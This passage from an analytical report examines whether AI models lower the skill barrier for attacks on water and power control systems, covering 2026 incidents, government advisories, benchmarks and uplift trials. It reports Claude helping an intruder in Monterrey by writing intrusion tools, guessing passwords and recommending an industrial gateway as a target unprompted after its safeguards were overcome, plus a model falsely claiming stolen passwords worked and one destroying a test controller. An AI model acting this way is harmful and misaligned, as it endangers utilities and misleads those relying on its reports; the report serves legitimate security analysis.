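No public report of the July campaign describes injuries or wrecked equipment, and officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe. CSIS rated the Georgia attack medium in severity and all the others lower.

The best-documented reason is that staff could operate the equipment by hand. Changing a password cuts off remote control but leaves the pump intact, so a worker can go to the site and run it. Manual operation was enough in Braham and New Jersey. CSIS slightly overstates the case when it credits manual control and backup water with preventing severe effects such as flooding, because the FBI and EPA received reports of flooding. Manual control also requires enough staff. Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators for water and wastewater together, and CISA reported that some utilities had to work by hand for a sustained period.

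The attackers' method also helped the defenders, because a lost connection alerts staff at once. The spring attacks were more dangerous because they falsified screens and disabled alarms, which can keep staff from noticing a problem.

The attackers' lack of process knowledge probably also limited the harm. The FBI and EPA say the effect on a victim depended on what its controller did, which model it was and whether staff could switch to manual operation. An attack on a controller that ran a pump could disrupt operations, while an attack on one that only monitored a tank was a nuisance. The attackers would have had to study each site to choose the most damaging controllers, and nothing in the public reports suggests they did so in July. More likely, they attacked whatever controllers they could reach, regardless of the probable effect.

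It is harder to say whether they also held back deliberately. According to Small Wars Journal, some analysts think Iran may have wanted to demonstrate a capability without using all of it, while others think the attacks may represent roughly what it can do. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told The Record that he doubted the attackers had any particular physical objective. He thought they wanted to show they could cut off water to military bases and data centres, and to weaken trust in the government. That would explain why they chose a crude method. But if the same people disabled safety instructions in the spring, they were not consistently avoiding danger.

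### Expertise was already a weak barrier

An attacker who is content with any disruption needs very little industrial expertise at a utility with an exposed controller and no proper password. A tool that supplies more expertise may therefore change less at such sites than analysts forecast. Those who expected toolkits to lower the skill barrier assumed that a lack of industrial expertise was holding attackers back.

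The timing of the attacks supports this. The weaknesses already existed, but CyberAv3ngers began its American campaign after the war in Gaza started, and the attacks of 2026 followed the outbreak of war with Iran. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the targets in March and July were small utilities with exposed controllers and default passwords, the same kind he had seen in 2023. The main change was that somebody had a stronger reason to attack them.

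A better tool could still increase the number of victims. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, and attackers hit perhaps a hundred in July, although it is unclear how many of the rest are exposed. Software that finds and handles unfamiliar controllers faster would let a small group attack more of them, and in August CISA warned that attackers were already using AI against exposed Siemens equipment. Attackers would again need more expertise if utilities took their controllers off the internet.

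The largest change would probably come in attacks meant to cause damage. In the spring, someone had to work out from a copied program which instructions kept a process safe, and few intruders can do that. A tool that explained such a program would help beginners more than one that helped them log in to an exposed controller, which they can mostly do already.

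## What have attackers used AI for against industrial targets?

Attackers have used AI to survey networks, write tools and look up how unfamiliar equipment works. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that AI helped an attacker disrupt an industrial process. Most of the evidence comes from an intrusion in Mexico, which investigators could follow in unusual detail, and from a much less detailed American warning about Siemens controllers. The rest comes from two pieces of malware: ZionSiphon, whose largely AI-generated code doesn't work, and Neural Override, which has no named victims.

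### The water utility in Monterrey

In late February 2026 the Israeli company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from servers controlled by an attacker who had been breaking into Mexican government bodies since December. The files included the attacker's instructions to AI models. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), a single operator gave 1,088 instructions, and the AI carried out 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. Check Point counts nine compromised agencies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations and a water utility.

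That utility serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked Dragos to help with this part of the investigation, and Dragos examined more than 350 artefacts, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker divided the work between two companies' models. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, ran and corrected the tools. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish, and the attacker used the results to give Claude new tasks.

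In January 2026, after the utility's office network had been compromised, the attacker told Claude to gather intelligence across it. Claude found a server with an industrial gateway, which is software that passes data between control equipment and the office network. The server also had a web page for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. Claude correctly identified the gateway's purpose, rated it a valuable target and recommended trying to get in. The attacker had not asked it to look for industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

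A single password protected the page. Claude consulted the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated attempts, all of which failed. The attacker then turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system or seen any part of the industrial network.

Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all using publicly known techniques, for tasks such as mapping a network and stealing passwords. Claude kept revising the program as parts of it failed, and in two days it turned a basic program for controlling compromised computers into one of professional quality. Dragos, an experienced firm, judges that this kind of development would traditionally take days or weeks and that the AI reduced it to hours, but nobody timed a person doing the same work.

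Schneier notes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* that the models' safeguards did not prevent the misuse, although Claude at first objected and Anthropic later banned the accounts.

### What the person asked for and what the model contributed

The table compares the two contributions using the five requirements for an industrial attack.

| Requirement | The person | The AI models | Result |
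|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the network | Chose the victim and ordered a survey of its office network | Wrote and ran the tools, found the gateway and tried to enter it | The attacker controlled parts of the office network but never entered the gateway |
| Ability to communicate with the equipment | Showed no such ability | Recognised the gateway and researched it | Untested, because the attacker reached no equipment |
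| Process knowledge | Showed none | Showed none of this plant | Untested |
| Execution against safety systems and operators | Made no attempt | Made no attempt | Untested |
| Motive | Wanted data | Recommended the gateway as a target | The attacker returned to data theft when the attempt failed |

All of this belongs to Stage 1 of Assante and Lee's model, the intrusion that comes before any work on the industrial process. The case therefore provides no evidence on whether AI could have helped the attacker affect the water supply.

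Dragos writes that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of operational technology (OT) and that the AI provided it. The knowledge Claude supplied was fairly modest, covering what a commercial product does and why a water utility would have it. An intruder who noticed the product's name could have looked this up online. Claude's main contribution was picking this server out of a large network for someone who wasn't looking for it. We can't know whether the attacker would have overlooked it otherwise.

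Claude did all this under fairly close direction. Over the whole Mexican campaign, the operator gave about one instruction for every five commands, though this is an average and Claude may have worked alone for long stretches.

Dragos notes that many more groups attack office networks than industrial equipment. It concludes from the case that an AI model that points out industrial systems could send some of the groups attacking office networks towards targets they would otherwise have ignored. WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing security information, also expects more attackers to become capable of targeting OT. Its notice, *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, adds that AI-enabled attacks are "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated".

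This effect is plausible, but it would do more to make intruders aware of industrial equipment than to give them a reason to attack it. A data thief who learns that a server leads to the pumps still has no reason to stop the pumps. An extortionist might have one, because threatening to stop them could support a larger ransom demand. In Monterrey, the attacker seems to have treated the gateway as just another target.

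Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, also uses the case to argue that companies need monitoring inside those networks because passwords and firewalls will become less effective as AI improves. This may be right, although the password in Monterrey withstood the attack.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write scripts for a widely used family of Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at American sites. The scripts were disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. They used freely available software that communicates with these controllers, and they could read and change a controller's memory, settings and program. The attackers were most interested in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial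 buildings.

These scripts went further than anything Claude did in Monterrey because they let attackers communicate with the equipment itself. The targeted equipment includes some safety controllers, the type TRISIS attacked, though the agencies don't report that anyone has altered a safety program.

The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts for industrial control systems (ICS), and that attackers use it to revise their code rapidly and adapt to defences. This is the strongest official statement so far that AI lowers the skill barrier for industrial attacks, but the agencies published little that would let anyone check it. They did not name any attacker, give the number of victims, describe what the attackers could do before they had AI, or explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. They may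 have secret evidence on all of these points, but they published no measurement of anyone's skill to support their judgement about expertise.

The scripts relied on known weaknesses. The security consultancy 1898 & Co. notes in its summary, *Active Threat Targeting Siemens S7 Series Programmable Logic Controllers*, that the agencies identified no new vulnerability. Attackers could use the scripts mainly because owners had left controllers open to the internet, often with default passwords or no password.

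The agencies assessed that the attackers were probably doing reconnaissance and preparation, testing their methods on particular models and learning about the sites so that they could disrupt the sites later. The agencies are not entirely clear about how far this had gone. They list changing data on controllers as something the attackers were already doing, but elsewhere describe it as something the attackers were preparing to do. Perhaps the attackers had altered some stored values as a test, without trying to affect a process. The agencies report no resulting disruption.

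Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, took a darker view. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), he called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and said the other half would take little effort. He is probably right about crude disruption. Someone who can already change a controller's settings can lock out its owner with little further work, as attackers did to American water utilities in July. But planned damage requires knowledge of the industrial process, and an attacker can get only part of that by reading a controller's memory, as Green and colleagues found with their laboratory tank.

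Some news coverage, such as Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), treated the July attacks and the agencies' warning as one story because the warning came only weeks later. The agencies did not say that the July attackers had used AI, and the method was simple enough not to require it.

### Does AI add industrial capability?

Dragos wrote in May 2026 that current AI models do not provide new capabilities specific to industrial systems. Three months later, the five agencies called AI-generated attack scripts "an evolution in threat actor capabilities". The two statements mostly concern different questions, so there is little conflict between them.

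Dragos and the agencies can both be right, because they were asking different questions. Dragos was asking whether AI lets attackers do something to industrial equipment that no attacker could do before, while the agencies were asking how much skill and time an attacker needs to do something already possible. The scripts the agencies describe combine public information, known weaknesses and free software, so they aren't novel in Dragos' sense. Dragos also agrees that attackers need less knowledge of OT as models get better at interpreting industrial protocols and software.

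Experts told Axios after the warning that AI was reducing the time and expertise attackers need to understand specialised equipment, but was not fundamentally changing how they break in. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its technical manuals before they could target it. An AI model can greatly reduce the time spent studying manuals. It is less useful as a substitute for having the device, because a script that looks correct may still fail on real equipment, as the tool for disabling relays did in Kyiv.

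Some disagreement remains about the size of the effect, which depends on how hard these scripts were to write before. Scripts for Siemens controllers were already much easier to write than those for most others, because people had worked out the protocol and published software for using it. FireEye had also found that most manufacturer-specific public tools were for Siemens products. A competent programmer could have written a basic script for reading a controller without AI. Someone who couldn't program would have struggled, and for that person the agencies' word "dramatically" may be accurate. AI would make a larger difference to experienced attackers if it could help them write scripts for an obscure or undocumented protocol, but the agencies do not report such a case.

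The two statements also rest on different evidence. The intrusion Dragos examined never reached a controller, so it could reveal little about how AI helps an attacker who gets that far. Dragos also based its general finding on its other investigations, which show what attackers had been doing by the spring of 2026 but don't set a limit on what the models can do. In October, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported a laboratory test in which AI models met every objective.

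Dragos also said it had not seen attackers use AI that compromises and disrupts infrastructure by itself. The agencies' account is consistent with this, because they describe people who use AI to write scripts and don't claim that the AI ran the operation.

A record like the one from Mexico would help investigators determine how much expertise the AI replaced in the Siemens case. They could see whether the attackers asked basic questions about the controllers, how often the scripts failed, and who found the mistakes.

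### Novices and skilled groups outside industry

AI has helped attackers more against targets outside industry. The best records of this come from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude, but the company chooses which cases to publish and sees little of what attackers do with other models.

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who sold ransomware and apparently could not have written the difficult parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. This is good evidence of uplift, meaning that the tool let a novice do more than they could have done alone. But ransomware targets are much alike, so the seller did not have to learn anything about a particular victim.

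In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group used 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users did. According to the paper, the group was unusual because it had built a system around Claude that let the model run free intrusion tools, judge the results and choose the next step. Building that system took skill, so here AI increased what already capable people could do. Anthropic reported at the time that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. A false result like this does little harm on an office network, but on a control network it could stop a process and expose the intruder.

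According to Check Point, independent researchers disputed the November report because Anthropic published no technical traces that others could check. Check Point considers the Mexican campaign a similar operation, but it was carried out by a criminal instead of a state, and a record of it was recovered.

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users had developed malware with Claude. Only 54 (6.5 percent) had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, which is how an intruder gets from the office computers towards the control equipment. So AI helped people prepare much more often than it helped them operate inside a network they had entered.

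The researchers gave each user a risk score based on their threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. The share of users with at least a medium score rose from about 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the next six. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more people with low or medium skill using Claude during live intrusions.

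This is useful evidence that skill matters less than it did, but the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented. The score measures how worrying the misuse was, not whether an attack succeeded. The researchers also sorted the activity with a general catalogue of attack techniques, so their figures don't show how many users were interested in industrial equipment.

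Under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an activist, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator who each attacked many victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled people. CyberScoop summarised the finding as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

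That summary is too broad for industrial attacks, because the criminals it describes mainly stole data, which requires no knowledge of industrial processes. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* uses the more careful heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

Skilled groups have also continued to benefit from AI. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking operator whose activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, an espionage group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products detected the malware and rewrote it until they no longer did, while the human mostly adjusted the agents' instructions. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations and spent several days analysing a stolen drone vision system to recover its design. Part of an industrial attacker's work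 is similar, because the attacker has to understand a specialised product from its software.

In one of the criminal cases, people suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as their claim and does not say they changed anything. If the claim is true, these data thieves happened upon control of physical devices, much as the attacker in Monterrey happened upon the gateway, but they got further.

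### What investigators may have missed

Check Point observes that investigators discovered every AI-run operation in its digest through the attackers' mistakes or the AI companies' monitoring. None of the victims' defences revealed that AI was involved. The attacker in the Mexican case left the records on a server that Gambit could reach. An attacker who avoids that mistake and runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no record with an AI company.

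The use of AI to prepare an attack can go undetected even when the physical disruption is noticed. For example, the attackers of spring 2026 could have had an AI model explain the copied controller programs without leaving any trace on the controllers. The agencies that investigated have not said whether this happened, and the attackers may well have had the expertise themselves. The known cases therefore don't reliably show how often attackers consult AI about industrial equipment.

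Security companies believe that attackers increasingly use AI against industrial targets. In November 2026, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) collected the views of several of these companies, and its example was still the Monterrey attack, which had happened ten months earlier. Samuel Linares of Accenture said the new models could guide someone who knows nothing about OT into doing very dangerous things. Doc McConnell of Finite State, a former CISA official, expected mainly an increase in ordinary attacks, because much of what he had seen in OT "does not require anything particularly novel".

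Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security said that writing code for a single victim used to be a poor investment because the attacker could not use it anywhere else. He now puts the cost at "$3 and three minutes" with an AI model, which would make even a rare system worth attacking. His figure doesn't include studying the plant, and none of the known attackers has yet shown that AI makes that equally cheap.

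## How well do AI models perform industrial attack tasks in tests?

In tests, the best AI models can plan attacks on industrial sites and send correct commands to simulated substation equipment. One model completed an attack on a small simulated network with industrial controls in three of ten attempts. The testers gave the models help that a real attacker might not have. No published test seems to have measured how much AI helps beginners attack industrial equipment by comparing those who use it with those who don't.

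In tests, researchers can start a model at any stage of an attack, including stages on which the known cases provide little evidence. The attacker in Monterrey never reached any equipment, and the agencies that warned about Siemens controllers published little about what AI had contributed.

### Planning attacks on described targets

Frenos, Brian Proctor's industrial security company, published the largest of these studies in October 2026. According to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), the company ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models, and 2,520 of those tests were attempts to build a complete attack plan. The researchers gave the model a specific objective and information about a potential target, such as the software that monitors a water treatment process. To succeed, the model had to put together the steps leading to that objective, but it did not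 have to carry them out.

Three of the ten models succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The strongest foreign open-weight model did slightly better than those three, at 36.2 percent, while the strongest American open-weight model reached 5.2 percent.

Frenos did not name the models, so other researchers can't repeat the comparison or tell how easily an attacker could get one of the three best. Knowing the names might also help explain why models of similar standing scored so differently. Some low scores could be due to refusals, because developers train many models to decline such requests. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple program to guide the models and that a better one could have raised the scores.

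The test is probably most informative about attackers who already have a plant's files, because Frenos gave the models information about the target. The attackers behind the 2016 blackout in Kyiv apparently had to survey the control network themselves. But state-aligned groups steal many such files, and a less-skilled attacker who obtained some would need help interpreting them. A model that turns a description of a site into a workable plan would provide part of that help.

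### Operating simulated substation equipment

The academic benchmark *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) comes close to testing whether AI can replace the knowledge in Industroyer. It has 81 tasks involving digital substation equipment. They cover two of the four protocols for which Industroyer had modules, including the one that lets devices label their own switches.

In 30 of the tasks, the model had to answer questions about a substation from its configuration files, such as which voltage levels and protection functions it had. In another 30, it had to find information in recorded network traffic. In the remaining 21, it had to connect to a simulated device and change something, such as the position of a breaker or the current at which a relay reacts. The researchers compared the written answers with the correct ones. For the device tasks, they checked whether the device's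 internal state had changed instead of relying on the model's report.

They also measured the effect of giving the models specialised tools that package the protocols' commands as ready-made functions. Without these tools, a model had to work almost entirely through an ordinary command line. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Configuration files, without the tools | Live tasks, without the tools | Live tasks, with the tools |
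|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (open-weight) | 86.4% | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 80.5% | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% | 39.9% | 57.2% |

The scores on configuration files suggest that AI can already extract much of the process knowledge that is written down, at least in this industry. Substation files use standard names for equipment, which makes them easier to read than the controller program that Green and colleagues tried to interpret without the engineers' notes. Finding a relay in a file is also easier than predicting what the grid will do once the relay stops working.

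With the tools, both open-weight models gained more than 50 percentage points on the live tasks and did better than GPT-5.1 had done without tools. The smallest model, GPT-5 nano, gained only 17 points, so the tools could not make up for a weak model. The tools contained their makers' knowledge of the protocols, much as Industroyer's modules did. This suggests that AI and toolkits can complement each other, with the model working out which command to send and the toolkit sending it correctly.

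On the live tasks, the models mistakenly tried to change values that the device only allowed them to read. They also had trouble with the older protocol and its unexplained equipment numbers. Industroyer's programmers had dealt with such numbers by trying every one in a range.

Keppler and colleagues write that accuracy was low on the most harmful live tasks, such as disabling a relay's protection. That can't be true of GPT-5.1 with the tools, since it completed nearly all the live tasks. Newer models would probably need less help.

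### Adapting an attack to a second controller

In September 2026, Forescout's research team, Vedere Labs, reported a small experiment on how much expert work it takes to make an existing attack work on a second device. The researchers had a working attack on one model of WAGO controller and used Claude to adapt it to a similar model. The controllers are general-purpose and the experiment involved no water equipment, although Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, connects the study with water utilities.

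Claude received the working attack, a copy of the second controller's built-in software and access to a real controller. Experts who had found the flaw in earlier research also helped. The goal was to run code of their choice on the controller without logging in.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 confirmed the flaw and crashed the controller, though one session followed the wrong path and produced an attack that didn't work. Gaining control of the controller was much harder. Claude pursued false leads until the researchers switched to the more capable Opus 4.6, told it where the flaw was and worked with it to analyse parts of the software. This final stage took about eight and a half hours of work over several days and cost $535.74 in model fees. Claude then needed only 12 minutes to write two different programs that ran on the controller.

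When the researchers asked Claude to extend the attack to gain lasting remote control, one of its attempts overwrote the wrong part of the laboratory controller's memory and permanently destroyed the device. At a plant, such a mistake might also stop the process and alert the staff, as the error in TRISIS did.

Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher might have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI. A beginner could not have given Claude the guidance it needed, so the experiment provides no evidence that a beginner could carry out this kind of attack. However, it was a single attempt on one device, and Opus 4.6 was about seven months old when the results came out. Few attackers would need this ability while so many controllers accept commands from anyone who can connect to them.

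### Complete attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of steps by itself. Unlike a set of short tasks, this tests whether the model can keep track of a long operation.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes one of the ranges, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Another, The Last Ones, simulates a company's office network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

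In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, but it failed on Cooling Tower. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the range's ordinary information technology (IT) section, so the failure revealed little about its industrial ability. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also got stuck on the IT steps. Analysts of industrial attack toolkits had assumed that many people could manage the break-in but few could manage the industrial part, which neither model reached on Cooling Tower.

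By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. No newer score for Cooling Tower seems to be public, although much stronger models have come out since.

The best recent evidence therefore comes from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which is an office network despite its name. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network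 on Its Own?* (2026).

This was easier than an attack with the public product would be, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, IT steps like those that stopped earlier models in Cooling Tower are unlikely to stop these models. An attacker using such a model without safeguards could probably get much closer to the control equipment of a poorly defended company than the attacker in Monterrey did. Zero Energy cannot show how reliably the model would then handle the equipment.

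### How the tests differ from real attacks

The table compares the four tests that involved industrial targets.

| Test | Help supplied | What counted as success | Best result | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frenos | Information about the target and an objective | A complete attack plan | About 90% for three models | Any action against equipment |
| CritBench | A connection to the device and, in some runs, protocol tools | A correct answer or a changed value in a simulated device | 98.1% of live tasks, for GPT-5.1 with the tools | The break-in, the operators and a working grid |
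| Forescout | A working attack on a similar controller and expert guidance | Running chosen code on a real controller | One success, then a destroyed controller | The plant around the controller |
| AISI's Cooling Tower | Access to the network | Completion of every step | 3 of 10 attempts | Defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms |

A plan that looks correct can still fail in practice. Industroyer's relay tool failed in Kyiv because its addresses were written incorrectly, but a test that scored only the plan might have counted it as a success. In CritBench, GPT-5.1 without the special tools answered almost every question about configuration files but completed only three-fifths of the live tasks.

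Frenos and CritBench also described the target to the models in advance. A real intruder has to work out which of many devices matter, often from incomplete or outdated files, and every search risks detection. Claude's discovery of the gateway in Monterrey suggests that AI may be good at this work. Thomas argues that AI's patience would let it map an industrial network slowly and quietly, which is plausible, but these tests can't confirm it.

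The lack of defenders in AISI's ranges matters less for targets that have few defenders themselves. A large power company may have staff who notice an intruder and block the connection, and AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Many small utilities have nobody watching their control networks. The water systems hit in July 2026 were easier targets than AISI's ranges in that their controllers were exposed. Operators at small utilities will still notice when a pump stops, though, and no range result shows how a model would deal with them.

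CritBench's most important omission is the physical process. Opening a breaker in the benchmark changes a value in a computer program, whereas opening a real one redirects current through other lines, may trigger automatic protection, and brings a crew to the substation. The benchmark also counts a weakened relay setting as a success, but at a real substation this would have no visible effect until a fault occurred. Slowik's reconstruction of the Kyiv attack suggests that the attackers hoped to cause damage during such a fault, while staff were restoring power. A model could complete every CritBench task without being able to predict when such a fault would occur.

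Recent attacks suggest that understanding the machinery still matters. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes the security company Kaspersky's review of roughly 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and those differed mainly in whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed valve settings in a refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Neither CritBench nor Forescout tested whether a model understands machinery like this, and Frenos tested it at most on paper.

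The laboratory test that Townsend reported in October seems to be a partial exception, because AI agents moved equipment at an unfamiliar site within minutes. Moving equipment on purpose goes further than changing a value in a simulation, but it is still different from damaging a plant protected by a safety system and staff.

Mistakes also have few consequences in a test. AISI can run a model ten times and report that it succeeded three times. An attacker at a real plant may get only one attempt, because a failure can reveal the intrusion. Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attempt can disrupt industrial equipment. A 30 percent success rate is therefore poor for an attacker who needs a particular result at one plant, but it could be enough for one who has a hundred similar targets and would accept any disruption.

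The tests make the models look weaker than they are, partly because AISI limits how much text a model can process in each attempt at a range. AISI expects scores to rise with a higher limit. Results also become outdated quickly, and attackers without access to the best closed models may not have to wait long for comparable open-weight ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind on its general tests.

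A single score also doesn't show how much a model's performance depends on the test setup. In CritBench, Qwen3.5 completed 25.5 or 82.4 percent of the live tasks, depending on its tools. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes ordinary benchmarks for varying only the model. The department's new testbed for power systems, Stormbreaker, lets researchers vary the instructions, tools and environment as well, and make a scenario harder until the model fails. The department has not yet published scores from Stormbreaker.

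### Do novices do better with AI?

A model's test score doesn't show uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's performance. The person might have completed the task without the model, or might fail with it because they ask the wrong questions or cannot recognise a wrong answer. Uplift trials therefore randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group does better merely because its members are more capable.

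In biology, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). Access to AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. A written test of the models could not have revealed this, because laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, such as how to carry out a procedure and notice that it is going wrong. Industrial attacks may similarly require practical knowledge that written tests don't measure. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much current ones would help.

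The closest equivalent for cyberattacks is a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people with different levels of skill were asked to complete three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models from that period, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The tasks involved networks, operating systems and software flaws, and their descriptions don't mention industrial equipment.

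Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience. AI helped most on the first questions, which suggests that it mainly helped novices get started. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused.

These results are weaker evidence against uplift than they may seem. Hardly anyone in either group completed the harder attacks, so those tasks could not have revealed a moderate benefit. Dividing 157 people by both skill and access to AI also leaves fairly small groups, in which a real difference can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

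They also went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which Claude can run commands itself. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that required no real knowledge of cyberattacks and intervened only when a process got stuck. In at least one case, a model made its task easier by using changes that another had left on the target.

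This second study had no group of novices, but it implies a large uplift on these particular tasks. People had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours even with a chatbot's advice. Claude Code did the work itself, so a user would only have to install it and tell it what to do. AI could replace more of what a novice lacks in a network attack than in biology, because a network attack has no manual step like handling samples in a laboratory.

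Forescout's researchers used the same two models through the same program and had to guide them for hours to adapt an attack to one controller. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that RAND's second result applies to industrial equipment. The models' training data probably included far more material about common operating systems than about the internal software of a WAGO controller.

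Contests are another way to compare AI with people. The company Alias Robotics entered its AI security agent in Dragos's 2025 industrial security contest. Such contests can show whether an agent solves the problems as well as human experts do, but not how much it would help a beginner.

An industrial uplift trial would need to include both complete beginners and trained intruders with no industrial background, because analysts expected toolkits to help both. Researchers would randomly assign participants from each group to work with or without AI on a training plant with real pumps, a safety system and an operator who responds. They would need to score each stage separately, from finding the right controller to producing a chosen physical effect, so that they could measure progress even if almost nobody finished. They would also need to record accidental stoppages separately from intended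 results. Some participants could receive a toolkit, with or without AI, to test whether the large benefit models got from CritBench's tools also appears when a person is in charge.

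## Where does the comparison between toolkits and AI hold, and where does it fail?

Toolkits and AI can both let people use knowledge they don't have, but so far they have supplied different kinds. Industroyer and TRISIS contained fixed knowledge of particular equipment, for use in the late stages of an attack. In the known cases, AI has mostly helped attackers in the early stages, though it has also helped them write scripts for industrial devices.

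| Requirement | Supplied by toolkits | Supplied by AI in known cases | Are the two alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the network | Little that the attackers needed | Network surveys, intrusion tools, lists of likely passwords | No, AI helps much more |
| Ability to communicate with the equipment | Commands for four protocols and one safety controller | Scripts for one well-documented family of controllers | Largely |
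| Process knowledge | Some general knowledge of substations | Recognition of an industrial gateway | Yes so far, since neither supplied much |
| Execution against safety systems and operators | Repeated commands, a wiper and two tools with errors in them | Nothing on record | Unknown |
| Motive | Nothing | At most, the suggestion of a target | Yes |

The scripts for Siemens controllers resemble the toolkits most closely, because they do the same job as one of Industroyer's protocol modules. The similarity in process knowledge may not last. A toolkit's makers could not have put the details of every plant into their software. An AI model might be able to work out those details from a plant's own files, but there is no record of an attacker using one for this.

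The differences are larger when the target changes, when something goes wrong, or when the user doesn't understand what they are looking at.

### Adapting to a new site

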